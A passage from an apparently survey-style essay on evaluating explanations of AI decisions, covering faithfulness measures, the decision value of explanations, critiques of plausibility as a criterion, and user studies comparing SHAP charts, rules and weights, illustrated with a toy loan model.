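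Mothilal and colleagues compared such scores with those from SHAP and from LIME, which fits a simple linear model around one input. On a German credit dataset with 20 features, scores based on the counterfactual generator DiCE had a correlation below 0.25 with either method, and sometimes a negative one. The two features that DiCE ranked highest in 98% of test cases were 13th and 18th in LIME's average ranking. DiCE is designed to find varied counterfactuals, which spreads the changes over more features. Scores from an older generator without this design agreed moderately with those from LIME and SHAP, so the scores depend heavily on which counterfactuals the search finds.

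They also tested LIME's and SHAP's rankings by looking for counterfactuals. On the German data, changing only one of the top three features altered the decision in less than half of the attempts, and often in less than 30%. Changing only features outside the top three almost always altered it. This is weak evidence against the rankings, because the first test changed a single feature while the second could change as many as seventeen.

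These explanations are all lists of feature scores, yet they still disagree. Converting an explanation changes its form, but a score for how often a feature changes in counterfactuals still measures something different from a score for the feature's contribution relative to a baseline. The same caution applies to turning scores into prose, as *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) does to compare the scores with free-text explanations on one prediction task.

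### Same explanation, same decision

Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, propose two measures of faithfulness that don't mention a form. If f is the model, e(x) is the explanation for input x, and x′ is another input drawn from the population, then

consistency at x = Pr( f(x′) = f(x), given that e(x′) = e(x) )

sufficiency at x = Pr( f(x′) = f(x), given that e(x) also applies to x′ )

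Consistency is the share of inputs with the same explanation that also get the same output. This differs from consistency in the Co-12 list, which requires identical inputs to get identical explanations. Sufficiency covers every input that fits the explanation, even those the system explained differently. For example, if a model labels one photograph "savannah" because it contains a zebra, it should give that label to every photograph containing a zebra, including one whose label is explained by a baobab tree.

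Suppose the lender gives the explanation "because of high debt" only to the refused applicant. Consistency is 1, because she is the only person in the group. For rules, sufficiency is the same as precision, which is 3/4 here because the model approves case 3 despite high debt.

Evaluators can use consistency to compare a rule with an example. Suppose one system explains every decision by whether income is steady, and another shows each applicant the closer of two prototypes, case 1 (approved) or case 8 (refused).

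| System | Cases with the first explanation | Cases with the second explanation | Consistency for the refused applicant | Average consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income rule | 1, 2, 3, 4 (steady) | 5, 6, 7, 8 (unsteady) | 1/4 | 13/16 |
| Prototypes | 1, 2, 3, 5 (shown case 1) | 4, 6, 7, 8 (shown case 8) | 1 | 13/16 |

In both systems, the first group has three approvals and one refusal, and the second has only refusals, so the averages are equal. But different people end up in the wrong group. The income rule puts the refused applicant with three people who got loans, while the prototypes do the same to case 5.

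Some forms of explanation get a perfect result automatically. Dasgupta and colleagues show that SHAP's consistency is always 1, because its scores add up to the output minus a constant. In the loan model, with all eight cases as the baseline, the scores add up to −3/8 for every refusal and +5/8 for every approval, so two people with the same scores must have had the same decision. A method that always assigned the whole sum to income would also have a consistency of 1. Full counterfactual cases also have this advantage when only two decisions are possible, since everyone who receives an approved case as a counterfactual must have been refused.

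Sufficiency favors rules in a different way. Measuring it requires a way to check whether an explanation applies to someone else, and feature scores usually don't come with one. *DISCRET* (2024), which presents a method for estimating treatment effects, therefore reports sufficiency only for methods that produce rules. Dasgupta and colleagues define which inputs a nearest counterfactual applies to by treating it as a claim that every input closer to the original than the counterfactual gets the original output. In the loan model, nobody is closer to the applicant than one change, so the claim covers only her and its sufficiency is always 1.

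Measuring consistency in practice also requires explanations that occur more than once, since the estimate counts any explanation that appears only once as 0. When Dasgupta and colleagues tested an explanation that highlighted every word of a film review, its estimated consistency was 0, although its actual consistency was 1 by definition. Exact SHAP scores rarely repeat either, so they grouped similar ones. On a dataset of adults' incomes, the estimate for SHAP was 0.02 without grouping, 0.15 when they grouped by the ranking of the features, 0.68 by the signs of the scores, and 0.95 when they rounded the scores coarsely.

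In the loan model, grouping can change an explanation's content as well as its estimate. If the lender reports only which feature has the largest score, ignoring the sign, that feature is income for every case except the refused applicant's. Approvals and refusals then share an explanation, and average consistency falls from 1 to 4/7. If the lender also reports the sign, consistency returns to 1.

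The ranking of explanation methods also depends on the population. Dasgupta and colleagues split the income dataset into two populations with different proportions of high earners. Rules from a method called Anchors were the most consistent in one population (0.93), and rounded SHAP scores were in the other (0.89). Researchers who claim that rules are more faithful than scores by this measure therefore need to specify both the population and the grouping.

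### The most an ideal user could gain

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, judge explanations by how much they could improve decisions. They describe a task by the available actions, the possible states of the world, the probability of each state, and a payoff u(a, s) for taking action a in state s. An ideal user knows all this, draws the right conclusions from any signal v, and picks the best action. With signals of type V, such a user expects to earn

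R(V) = average over v of [ max over a of E( u(a, s), given v ) ]

With no signal, the highest expected utility is R(∅) = max over a of E( u(a, s) ). The value of the signal is R(V) − R(∅).

A surprising consequence is that an ideal user who already has the input and the prediction gains nothing from an explanation calculated from them. The proof assumes that the user knows how inputs, predictions and states of the world are related. The refused applicant doesn't know the lender's model, so an explanation can still be valuable to her.

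Suppose she has to decide whether to clear her debt before reapplying. She earns 1 point if she clears it and this would get her the loan, or if she leaves it and clearing it wouldn't have helped. Otherwise she earns 0. Her brother, who has the same debt and record but unsteady income, earns points in the same way for deciding whether to apply. An auditor earns 1 point for correctly predicting the decision in one of the other seven cases, chosen at random.

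The table gives the best expected score in each task, assuming that all models consistent with the refusal are equally likely. These scores are based on the literal content of one explanation of each kind, whereas the full definition averages over all the explanations a method might give.

| What the user receives | Models left | Applicant | Brother | Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The refusal only | 128 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
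| Rule: high debt and a flawed record mean refusal | 64 | 1/2 | 1 | 4/7 |
| Counterfactual: approved with low debt | 64 | 1 | 1/2 | 4/7 |
| Scores, with an ideal applicant as baseline | 32 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 4/7 |
| Scores, with all eight cases as baseline | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The value of an explanation is its score minus 1/2, the score anyone can expect from knowing only that the application was refused. The rule is therefore worth 1/2 to the brother and nothing to the applicant, and the reverse is true of the counterfactual. The auditor has no reason to prefer either explanation.

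More information helps the applicant only if it bears on the choice she has to make. The scores with an ideal applicant as baseline rule out more models than the rule or the counterfactual does, but they are useless for the first two tasks because she can't tell from them whether one improvement would be enough.

The last row shows how this approach separates missing information from information that is hard to use. An ideal user could work out the lender's model from the three scores. If real applicants with these scores still did no better than chance, the problem would be the form, or the users' lack of training with it. If applicants with the rule did no better than chance, they would be doing as well as an ideal user, because the rule doesn't cover cases where debt is low.

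### What real users gain

Measuring how much people actually gain from an explanation requires an experiment. Guo and colleagues call this gain the explanation's behavioral value, and define it as the average payoff of people who receive the explanation minus that of people who don't. Jessica Hullman points out in *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?* that when this difference is close to zero, the experiment alone can't show whether the explanation failed or the task left little room for improvement.

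To distinguish these possibilities, Guo and colleagues also calculate how much an ideal user could improve people's unaided decisions by using an explanation. They applied this calculation to an earlier experiment in which participants judged whether product reviews were positive. Almost none of the explanations contained useful information beyond what participants' own judgments reflected, so redrawing them would probably not have helped. The measured effects on accuracy were correspondingly small, between −2 and +1 percentage points.

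In another experiment, participants did poorly at spotting fake hotel reviews without help. Heatmaps that highlighted important words raised their accuracy by 10 points, and examples of similar reviews raised it by 8. But highlighting random words raised it by 7, and all three confidence intervals overlap. The comparison therefore gives little reason to prefer heatmaps to examples, and participants may have benefited from something other than the information in the highlights.

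In a third test, some of the available information went unused. Qwen3-14B, a language model acting as the user, judged whether another language model's training data had included toxic comments, using up to five features extracted from that model's internal activity. The information available to an ideal user stopped growing after three features. Qwen3-14B's improvement kept rising, from 2 points with three features to 4 with five, but stayed well below what was possible. Because the user was a language model, the result doesn't show how people would perform.

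Guo and colleagues also ranked forms directly by their value to an ideal user who sees only the explanation. In a task about whether to biopsy a patient, based on chest X-rays and other records, similar cases and counterfactual cases had more value than LIME or SHAP scores. Guo and colleagues warn that such a ranking may not match usefulness in practice. Another reason for caution is that the unknown state in this task is whether the patient has the disease, so an example can have a high value because it resembles the patient, even if a doctor learns little from it about how the model works.

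This calculation also depends on grouping. X-rays and their explanations rarely repeat, so the researchers sorted them into clusters before estimating values. They recommend showing participants in a user study the same simplified material, because otherwise people could outperform the supposedly ideal user.

### Scales without a task

Explanations can also be compared on a scale that doesn't depend on any particular task, which might seem fairer. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) start with the models that a reader considers possible, keep those that fit the prediction, and then keep those that also fit the explanation. This is the same procedure as counting the loan models that an explanation leaves. The researchers call an explanation informative if, for some random samples of inputs, the models left after the explanation can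 produce fewer patterns of decisions than those left before it.

By this standard, many common explanations are uninformative when the model could be arbitrarily complex. SHAP scores are uninformative if the model could be any decision tree, and so are counterfactuals if it could be any smooth function. A counterfactual that guarantees only a different output fixes the model's output for a single case, such as an applicant with exactly €8,000 of debt, and a sufficiently irregular model could give any output for everyone else. If the counterfactual is also guaranteed to be the nearest one, it is informative, because every closer case must get the original output.

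The same methods become informative when the reader knows that the model is simple. Knowing that the tree has few levels is enough for SHAP, and knowing that the output can't change too quickly between similar inputs is enough for counterfactuals. Günther and colleagues conclude that providers should supply this information with the explanation.

The reader's assumptions can also reverse which form of explanation is more informative. A reader who assumes that merits never count against anyone learns from the counterfactual but not from the rule. Another reader may have seen an advertisement promising a loan to everyone with steady income and low debt. After the refusal, that reader still considers 32 models possible. The counterfactual rules out none of them, while the rule rules out 16.

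Guo and colleagues describe a way to compare explanations without choosing a task, based on the statistician David Blackwell's work in the 1950s. One explanation ranks above another only if an ideal user could do at least as well with it in every possible task. Often neither explanation meets this standard. For example, the rule and the counterfactual can't be ranked because the brother does better with one and the applicant with the other.

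Blackwell's comparison assumes a reader who can do any calculation without effort. For such a reader, no explanation of a model's decisions could be better than the complete model, even if it contained billions of numbers. The Court of Justice of the European Union, however, has held that handing over the algorithm is not a sufficient explanation.

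## The argument against judging explanations by their likeness to human ones

The comparisons in the previous section depend on assumptions about what the reader already knows or wants to do. Many researchers avoid these assumptions by asking people to explain a decision and scoring the AI's explanation by how closely it matches theirs. In the 2025 revision of *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?*, Jin and colleagues argue that the field should stop using this likeness, which they call plausibility, to evaluate or improve explanation methods.

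### How researchers measure plausibility

Jin and colleagues define plausibility as

P = similarity(E_human, E_AI)

where E_human is a person's explanation, E_AI is the AI explanation, and both have the same form. One way to measure it is to ask people how reasonable an explanation looks. The other is to calculate it. Annotators mark the words or the parts of an image that justify a label, and a program compares the set they marked, A_human, with the set that the AI explanation highlights, A_AI. A common formula is intersection over union (IoU), the number of features in both sets divided by the number in at least one:

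IoU = |A_human ∩ A_AI| / |A_human ∪ A_AI|

The refused applicant has a steady income, high debt and a flawed repayment record. Suppose a loan officer reads her file and marks the debt and the repayment record as the reasons to refuse her. An explanation that highlights the same two features has an IoU of 2/2 = 1. An explanation that highlights income and debt has an IoU of 1/3, because it shares one feature with the officer's and the two explanations cover three features between them.

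Suppose the lender's model had been trained on corrupted data and, as a result, refused everyone with steady income. A faithful explanation of the refusal would highlight income alone and have an IoU of 0. A false explanation that highlighted debt and record would have an IoU of 1, because the formula compares the explanation with a human one and doesn't involve the model.

Measures for text work in a similar way. *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026), a study of hate speech detection, describes one that counts a match when the IoU reaches a threshold such as 50%, and another that compares the explanation with the annotation word by word. A third measure uses no threshold and checks whether the words annotators marked get higher scores than the rest. According to the study, the first two ignore degrees of importance, depend on fixed thresholds and miss equivalent meanings. If a comment contains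 the same insult in two wordings, and the annotator marks one while the explanation highlights the other, the overlap is zero.

Plausibility, which Nauta and colleagues call coherence, was the most popular of the twelve criteria in their review. According to Jin and colleagues, 62 (34%) of the review's 181 papers with a quantitative evaluation used it. Those papers date from 2014 to 2020, but newer work such as the hate speech study still measures plausibility.

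Since IoU needs two sets of features, it can't compare a heat map with a rule or a counterfactual. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, adds that such measures may not suit explanations in ordinary language, which have no single correct answer to compare with. A plausibility score therefore rates content within one form and can't show whether a different form would have helped the reader more.

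### What people expect from an explanation

People usually assume that an explanation gives the real reasons for a decision, and that sound reasons tend to accompany sound decisions. A patient relies on both assumptions when a doctor explains a diagnosis.

Jin and colleagues argue that neither assumption holds automatically for AI. An explanation method can produce convincing reasons that the model never used, or convincing reasons for a wrong answer. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a text generator that learns to explain a model's decisions by imitating explanations people wrote. Its training favors convincing text, but nothing guarantees that the text describes the model.

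Comparing an explanation with a human one can't show whether the model actually used the reasons given, which a faithfulness test can check. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) argues that people's prior knowledge is independent of the model, so an explanation's agreement with that knowledge provides no useful information about the model's inner mechanism.

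Jin and colleagues go a little too far when they use a causal diagram to argue that a given AI explanation's plausibility and faithfulness are independent. This holds only if human knowledge had no influence on the model. A model that grades tumors may well have learned from grades that doctors supplied, in which case the doctors' reasons and the model's could have a common source. A faithful explanation would then tend to resemble a doctor's, and a poor match would be some evidence that the model or the explanation method had gone wrong. But their argument requires only the weaker claim that a good match can't replace a faithfulness test, and the corrupted loan model is enough to establish that.

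The assumption that sound reasons accompany sound decisions matters most when the model is wrong. Jin and colleagues call a plausible explanation of a wrong prediction a misleading explanation. If a hospital keeps its model and switches to the method whose explanations look most human, the model makes the same errors, but more of them come with a convincing explanation. In their example, the model is right 90% of the time and the more plausible method leads doctors to accept its answer in an extra 5% of cases. A tenth of those answers are wrong, so doctors accept wrong answers in an extra 0.5% of all cases.

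One objection is that the doctors also accept right answers in an extra 4.5% of cases. If they are right 80% of the time without help, then deciding for themselves in all the cases where they newly accept the AI's answer, right or wrong, would have led to errors in 1% of all cases. The more plausible method halves those errors. Jin and colleagues accept that following a more accurate AI improves accuracy, but reply that the hospital could get the same improvement, or more, by letting the AI decide without any explanation.

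They also think choosing explanations for their plausibility works against part of the purpose of explanations, which is to expose a model's errors, biases and shortcuts. They compare an explanation to a peer reviewer or a red team (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses). Choosing them for plausibility is then like rewarding reviewers for making every paper look good.

The objection doesn't apply in the same way when researchers train the model itself to use the features that experts use, an approach known as being "right for the right reasons". Plausibility can then rise because the model has improved. Jin and colleagues compare an explanation method to the lens of a telescope, which reveals an object without changing it. In this comparison the model is the object, so a better match after retraining reflects a change in the model and isn't evidence of a better explanation method.

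### A bee on a flower

Some researchers value plausibility because they expect plausible explanations to be easier to understand. Jin and colleagues reply with three imagined explanations from their model that tells bees from flies.

| Explanation | Plausibility | Ease of understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Heat map on a region people wouldn't use | low | low |
| Heat map on features people would use | high | higher |
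| Heat map on a flower, with text that names the flower's features | low | higher |

With the first heat map, people can't tell what the model found in the region or why it matters. With the second, they can fill in the missing steps from what they already know about bees. With the third explanation, they don't have to, because the text states what the model used. A flower is a poor reason to call an insect a bee, and an expert wouldn't give it, but the reader can follow how the model reached its answer.

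Jin and colleagues credit the new form for the improvement, but the text, like the captions discussed earlier, also adds content. If it names the petals, for example, it rules out the possibility that the model is responding to a patch of yellow or a blurred background. To test the effect of form alone, an experimenter would have to give a second group the same information in pictures, perhaps with altered photographs showing that the model's answer changes only when the petals are removed.

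This weakness doesn't affect the main conclusion that an explanation can be easy to understand without resembling a human one. Understanding improves while plausibility stays low, whether the form or the content causes the improvement. The example is a thought experiment, however, so it doesn't measure how much real readers would gain.

Jin and colleagues also claim that plausible features are sufficient for understanding, which is harder to accept. A reader who sees a heat map on the insect's head may assume that the model used the antennae when it used the eyes, and wrongly feel that she understands the model. They admit that even a highly plausible heat map leaves some ambiguity, and that raising a plausibility score from 0.1 to 0.4 may not help readers.

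If the flower explanation is faithful, it is the most useful of the three for checking the model, because it shows that the model will probably mistake a fly on a flower for a bee. Ranking the explanations by overlap with human annotations would favor the heat map on the insect, even though that heat map would misrepresent the model. Human ratings might give a different result, since the text could make the flower explanation more convincing without making it more like an expert's. Jin and colleagues therefore direct this part of their argument mainly at calculated plausibility.

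### Neurosurgeons and heat maps

Jin and colleagues reanalyzed an earlier experiment with 35 neurosurgeons for evidence that plausible explanations make people accept an AI's answer. For each of 25 brain scans, the surgeons first graded the tumor as high or low, then saw the AI's grade with a heat map of the regions that influenced it, and then made a final decision. They also rated from 0 to 10 how closely the highlighted area matched their clinical judgment.

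| Final decision | Number of decisions | Mean rating of the heat map | Median rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI | 649 | 6.45 | 7 |
| Disagreed with the AI | 95 | 3.82 | 4 |

The difference in ratings was statistically significant. High ratings were still linked to agreement after the researchers adjusted for how easy each scan was, measured by the surgeons' average accuracy on it.

Jin and colleagues conclude that plausible explanations make doctors more likely to accept the AI's answer. But the surgeons rated each heat map against their own judgment, so one who had already decided that the AI was wrong may have given its heat map a low rating for that reason. Adjusting for the difficulty of the scan doesn't remove this possibility. The researchers also acknowledge that, with only two grades to choose from, a surgeon could agree with the AI without having been influenced by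 it. A stronger experiment would show every surgeon the same AI answer and give a randomly chosen half of them a more plausible heat map.

The table also doesn't separate the AI's right answers from its wrong ones, and the claim that plausibility misleads people depends on that distinction. In an earlier study of brain and knee scans, some of the same researchers found no significant difference in plausibility between heat maps for correct and incorrect predictions. If that is typical, a doctor can't use the plausibility of a heat map to tell when the model is wrong.

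In a further analysis, Jin and colleagues compared 16 explanation methods on 370 brain tumor predictions from five models with an average accuracy of 89%. They measured plausibility as the share of highlighted features that fell inside human-drawn tumor outlines. The methods with higher average plausibility produced more misleading explanations.

More plausible methods produced more misleading explanations partly because of how "misleading" was defined. Every method explained the same predictions, so the number of wrong ones was fixed, and a wrong prediction counted as misleading only if its explanation was highly plausible. More plausible methods were therefore bound to produce more misleading explanations unless they were plausible mainly for correct predictions. The finding still suggests that the methods generally were not selective in this way. The methods also differed in faithfulness.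 The same tendency appeared among the five most faithful ones, but five are too few for a statistical test.

### When a human and an AI do better together

A human and an AI achieve complementary performance if the two together are more accurate than either is alone. Jin and colleagues prove that this is impossible if the plausibility of explanations is unrelated to whether the AI is right. If the AI's accuracy is m, the human's is h, and the human accepts a share a of the AI's answers, then the team's accuracy is

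t = a·m + (1 − a)·h

This is a weighted average of m and h, so it can't exceed the larger of the two. The formula assumes that:

- the human either adopts the AI's answer or gives their own;
- how often the human accepts an answer doesn't depend on whether the AI is right;
- the human is equally accurate in every kind of case, including the cases where the AI is wrong.

Suppose the AI is right in 80 of 100 cases and a doctor working alone is right in 70. The table shows three ways the doctor could use the AI.

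| What the doctor does | AI answers accepted | Doctor's own answers | Team accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts half of the answers at random | 40 right, 10 wrong | 35 right, 15 wrong | 75% |
| Accepts 90% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones | 72 right, 8 wrong | 14 right, 6 wrong | 86% |
| Accepts answers only in cases she finds hard | 40 right, 10 wrong | 50 right, 0 wrong | 90% |

If the doctor accepts the AI's answers at random, the team scores 75%, halfway between her score and the AI's. More plausible explanations could persuade her to accept more answers, but even if she accepted every answer, the team would only reach the AI's 80%.

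The team reaches 86% when something helps the doctor tell right answers from wrong ones. She then rejects only 20 answers, 8 of them correct, and her own judgment is right in 14 of those 20 cases. Jin and colleagues prove a second theorem, which gives the condition for complementary performance. With these accuracies, the doctor has to reject wrong answers at more than 12/7 (about 1.7) times the rate at which she rejects right ones. The required ratio is smaller when the human and the AI are closer in accuracy, and the researchers' simulations show the same pattern.

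In the last row of the table, the doctor is no longer equally accurate in every kind of case. She is right in all 50 easy cases and in 20 of the 50 hard ones, so her average is still 70%. The AI is right 80% of the time in both groups. If she accepts the AI's answers only in the hard cases, she accepts as many right and wrong answers as she did at random, so her acceptance is unrelated to whether the AI is right, yet the team reaches 90%. She only needs to know which cases she finds hard. The theorem is correct under its assumptions, but it doesn't prove that a team using uninformative explanations can never beat its better member.

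Knowing one's own limits doesn't guarantee success either. In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg study people and AI systems that attach accurate probabilities to their yes/no predictions. They prove that any fixed rule for combining these probabilities into a decision will, in some situations, do worse than the least accurate of them, unless the rule essentially always defers to the same one. The theorem concerns guarantees across all possible situations, so it is compatible with the doctor's success in this one.

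Experiments broadly support the critics. Bansal, Wu and colleagues report in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that explanations had improved team performance in earlier studies only where the AI alone did better than both the human and any of the teams, so people in those studies would have done better still by always following the AI. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) adds that explanations can increase over-reliance, where people trust the AI even when it is wrong. These findings concern explanations in general, so they don't show that plausibility was the cause.

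### Defenses of plausibility

*Understanding User Preferences in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) calls plausibility the most fundamental property of an explanation and a necessary condition for every purpose. But if plausibility means likeness to an expert's explanation, it can't be necessary when the purpose is to find faults in a model. A faithful explanation of the model that relies on flowers has to be implausible in this sense.

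*Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* (2024) argues more carefully that an explanation must be intelligible to be useful, and plausible to be intelligible, because plausibility is important for making sense of things. The flower explanation is a counterexample here too, but it is consistent with a weaker claim. An explanation probably has to connect with something the reader already understands, even if no expert would have given it. A reader can follow the flower explanation partly because she knows that bees visit flowers.

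Some of the disagreement is about what "plausibility" means. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) defines it as agreement with the user's understanding of how the model works, whereas Jin and colleagues compare an explanation with human knowledge of the task. The biomedical paper describes both plausibility and faithfulness as desirable, but warns that an explanation that is plausible but not faithful may deceive users.

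Dembinsky and colleagues keep plausibility among their criteria because it makes explanations easier to interpret and more acceptable to people. Ease of interpretation is a reasonable goal, but the critics worry about greater acceptance, since it helps only if people become more willing to accept specifically the right answers.

The best argument for human annotations is that some models ought to reason as experts do. A hospital may want its model to grade a tumor from the tumor itself, not from a label that the scanner printed in the corner of the image. A radiologist's outline of the tumor is then a fair standard for the model, but the hospital can apply it only with explanations that have already passed a faithfulness test. Otherwise it can't tell whether the model or the explanation method is responsible for a misplaced heat map. *Towards Transparent AI* (2025) also describes this difficulty.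 If the explanations are faithful, a low IoU between the heat map and the outline is evidence that the model relies on the wrong parts of the image and needs to be fixed.

Likeness to human explanations is a less suitable standard when the aim is discovery. A model might grade tumors correctly from a pattern that radiologists have never noticed. Its explanations would then score badly because they differ from those a radiologist would give, even though that difference is what makes them interesting. Jin and colleagues therefore treat implausible reasons for right answers as potentially valuable.

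A ranking of explanation methods on one annotated dataset may not apply to another either. When Jin and colleagues compared the plausibility of twelve methods on the brain and knee scans, the results were only moderately correlated. Every comparison involved a model and a task as well as a method, and the knee models were much less accurate than the brain models, at 70%.

### Plausibility as a warning sign

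Jin and colleagues still see a use for plausibility scores, as an intermediate step in measuring how useful explanations are. For this purpose, the scores need to differ between right and wrong predictions. Suppose an AI is right 80% of the time and a hospital can choose between two explanation methods. Method A has a plausibility of 0.8 whether the AI is right or wrong. Method B has a plausibility of 0.7 when the AI is right and 0.3 when it is wrong, an average of 0.62. Method A would score higher on an ordinary benchmark, but only method B warns doctors when the AI is wrong.

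Method B would have the same advantage even if its explanations were unfaithful, or weren't explanations at all. The hospital could give doctors a similar warning by displaying the AI's confidence in each answer, if the AI was less confident when it was wrong. Jin and colleagues accept that any such signal could help a team achieve complementary performance. Explanations therefore have to do better than a single number to justify the extra reading. According to *In Search of Verifiability*, most papers have found that they are no better at producing complementary performance than displaying the AI's accuracy or confidence.

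## Experiments that change the form or the display

In a fair comparison of two forms, both groups see the same content in comparable renderings and answer the same questions. Few user studies meet all these conditions, but several hold enough constant to isolate the effect of one difference.

### The same scores in three charts

The way an explanation is drawn is the easiest thing to change alone. *Evaluating the utility of feature importance visualizations in SHAP* (Collaris, Liang and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of drawing SHAP scores. The scores explained a model's prediction of the price of a house in Boston from twelve features, including the local crime rate and the number of rooms. A bar chart gives each feature's score its own bar. A waterfall plot sets the bars end to end, from the model's average prediction to its prediction for this house. A force plot lays the bars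 along a single line, with the positive scores on one side of the prediction and the negative scores on the other.

Each of 267 participants answered nine questions about one chart, then nine more about a different chart of another house. In each set, two questions were about which features mattered most, four about the direction of a feature's effect, and three about the combined effect of several features. The last three should be easier with the waterfall plot, which shows how the scores add up.

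On the first chart people saw, the waterfall plot had no significant advantage over the bar chart for any kind of question, though it did slightly better on some questions when it came second. The force plot did worse than both. In the researchers' statistical model, a typical participant had about an 87% chance of correctly answering a question about which features mattered most with the bar chart, 88% with the waterfall plot and 77% with the force plot. The force plot's disadvantage disappeared when people saw it second, so a little practice with another chart may be enough to overcome it.

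Some of the trouble could have come from odd design choices, such as placing positive scores on the left, so Collaris and colleagues redrew the force and waterfall plots and repeated the experiment with 279 other people. The results were similar overall. The redrawn force plot no longer did much worse than the bar chart, but the evidence for that improvement was weak. They tentatively recommend bar charts and advise against force plots. The evidence supports the advice against force plots well for people new to the standard design, but less well for anyone else.

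The results don't show that the bar chart and the waterfall plot are equally good. Given the margin of error, the waterfall plot could be four or five percentage points better or worse on the questions about which features mattered most. The two charts also differ slightly in content, because the waterfall plot includes the average prediction and a plain bar chart of the scores doesn't. This extra information should have helped, but the researchers suggest that the effort of reading a busier chart canceled out the benefit.

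None of the charts prevented one common mistake. When asked what would happen to the predicted price if a feature increased, 91% of participants inferred a rise or fall from the SHAP scores. Those scores compare the house's actual features with a baseline and don't give the effect of a further change, so a better chart of the same scores can't provide that information.

Speech would be a bigger change of rendering than any of these. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Comparing Voice and Text Explainability* (Rajhans and Khawarey, 2026) reports that text conveys more information per unit of mental effort, while voice brings trust closer to the model's actual reliability. Both results are hypotheses that could be tested on people, because all 360 data points come from a simulation that assumes how much mental load each explanation causes and how much a listener or reader can handle. Efficiency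 is the information retained divided by the load, and longer messages count as a heavier load, so the advantage of text depends on the values that Rajhans and Khawarey chose.

### Different scores in the same chart

An experimenter can also keep the form and the chart and change the content. Rago, Palfi and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension*, did this with QCancer, a tool that estimates a patient's risk of cancer. They compared SHAP with a simpler method called Occlusion-1, which resets one feature at a time to its baseline value:

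score of feature i = f(x) − f(x with feature i at its baseline value)

SHAP averages such differences over many combinations of the other features. Both methods produce feature scores, and both used a healthy 40-year-old as the baseline.

The loan model shows how much the content can differ. With the ideal applicant as the baseline, Occlusion-1 gives the refused applicant 0 for income, −1 for debt and −1 for her repayment record. She can tell from these scores, but not from her SHAP scores of 0, −1/2 and −1/2, that either low debt or a clean record would have been enough to get her the loan.

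Occlusion-1 scores don't add up to anything useful. For one fictitious patient with a predicted cancer risk of 31.9%, the six largest scores were 30.8 for difficulty swallowing, 28.7 for age, 22.1 for indigestion, 17.7 for heavy smoking, 11.3 for loss of appetite and −2.2 for body mass index. They add up to 108, more than three times the risk they are meant to explain.

Rago and colleagues tested 94 members of the public and 69 medical students. Everyone saw SHAP scores as a chart. Half of each group also saw Occlusion-1 scores as a chart, and the other half saw them as a bulleted list of sentences. Participants rated how well they understood each explanation from 0 to 10. The table gives the estimated differences in these ratings and marks the statistically significant ones with an asterisk.

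| Comparison | What changes | Public | Medical students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion-1 chart instead of SHAP chart | content | +0.04 | +0.51 |
| Occlusion-1 text instead of Occlusion-1 chart | rendering | +1.06* | −0.09 |
| Occlusion-1 text instead of SHAP chart | both | +0.80* | +0.67* |

Rago and colleagues conclude that format is often more important than content. The public's ratings are consistent with this, since they rose when text replaced the chart and barely changed when only the scores were different. The estimates for the medical students are in the opposite direction, although neither is significant. The students also trusted the Occlusion-1 chart more than the SHAP chart (by 0.57 points, p = .035), and these charts differed only in content.

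The researchers left out one combination, SHAP as text, because they saw no way to explain a SHAP score in a sentence that most people would understand. But a bulleted list of the same scores would have represented SHAP as well as their chart did, and would have shown whether text helps with both methods.

The ratings are also poor evidence of understanding. When participants had to pick the correct description of the scores from four options, neither method had a significant advantage, and only the medical students looking at Occlusion-1 were reliably better than chance. Yet the average ratings of understanding ranged from 5.5 to 6.8 out of 10.

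### Scores with and without a sign

Removing the signs from the scores is a smaller change of content. *CoAX* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) distinguishes feature attribution, which shows whether each feature counts for or against the prediction, from feature importance, which keeps only the scores that favor the prediction and sets the rest to zero. The refused applicant's attributions of +5/24, −7/24 and −7/24 become importance scores of 0, 7/24 and 7/24 for the refusal, so she can no longer see that her steady income helped.

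The researchers asked 20 students to think aloud while predicting a model's decisions from five features. With attributions, everyone used the same method. They compared the bars on each side, concentrated on the largest, and chose the side with more weight. With importance scores, people came up with three different methods:

- Some recalled earlier cases with similar values for the highest-scoring features.
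- Some worked out from earlier cases which way each feature pushed, and then added up the scores as if they had the signs.
- Some looked for patterns in the scores alone and ignored the values, which is unreliable because a feature's importance depends on its value.

A few participants gave up on the explanation. One student had tried to use the importance scores but found that predictions based on them were still sometimes wrong. These interviews show how people fill in missing content, but 20 participants are too few to establish how common each method is.

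The students were doing a forward simulation task, the usual way to measure simulatability with people. A participant sees an input, sometimes with an explanation, and predicts the model's output. Signed scores can make this too easy. SHAP scores add up to the output minus a constant, so a participant who adds them may just be reading the answer off the chart. A correct prediction then shows that she can read the explanation, but not that she could predict the decision for the next applicant. Researchers can address this by using a global explanation, which doesn't display the answer for any one case, or by taking the explanation away and testing people from memory.

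### Rules and weights that agree equally often with the model

*Rules or Weights?* varies both the form and the display. The researchers trained one neural network to classify wines as high or low quality, and another to classify mushrooms as edible or poisonous, each from six features. They built two surrogates for each network, a decision tree and a linear model. To make the comparison fair, they selected cases so that each surrogate agreed with the network 90% of the time.

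The 340 participants saw rules (the tree), weights, or a mixture of the two. They first predicted the network's output in 40 cases, sometimes with the explanation in view and sometimes from memory. In another 40 cases they did a counterfactual simulation task, changing one feature to try to change the network's output. The labels were "Type 1" and "Type 2", so that nobody could rely on what they knew about mushrooms. A further 300 people failed a comprehension check and didn't take part, so the results apply only to people who could already read the displays.

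Rules and weights differed clearly in three comparisons:

| Task | Rules | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the output for mushrooms, explanation in view | 78.7% | 65.6% |
| Predict the output for wine, from memory | 63.9% | 72.3% |
| Change the output for wine | 26.8% | 43.6% |

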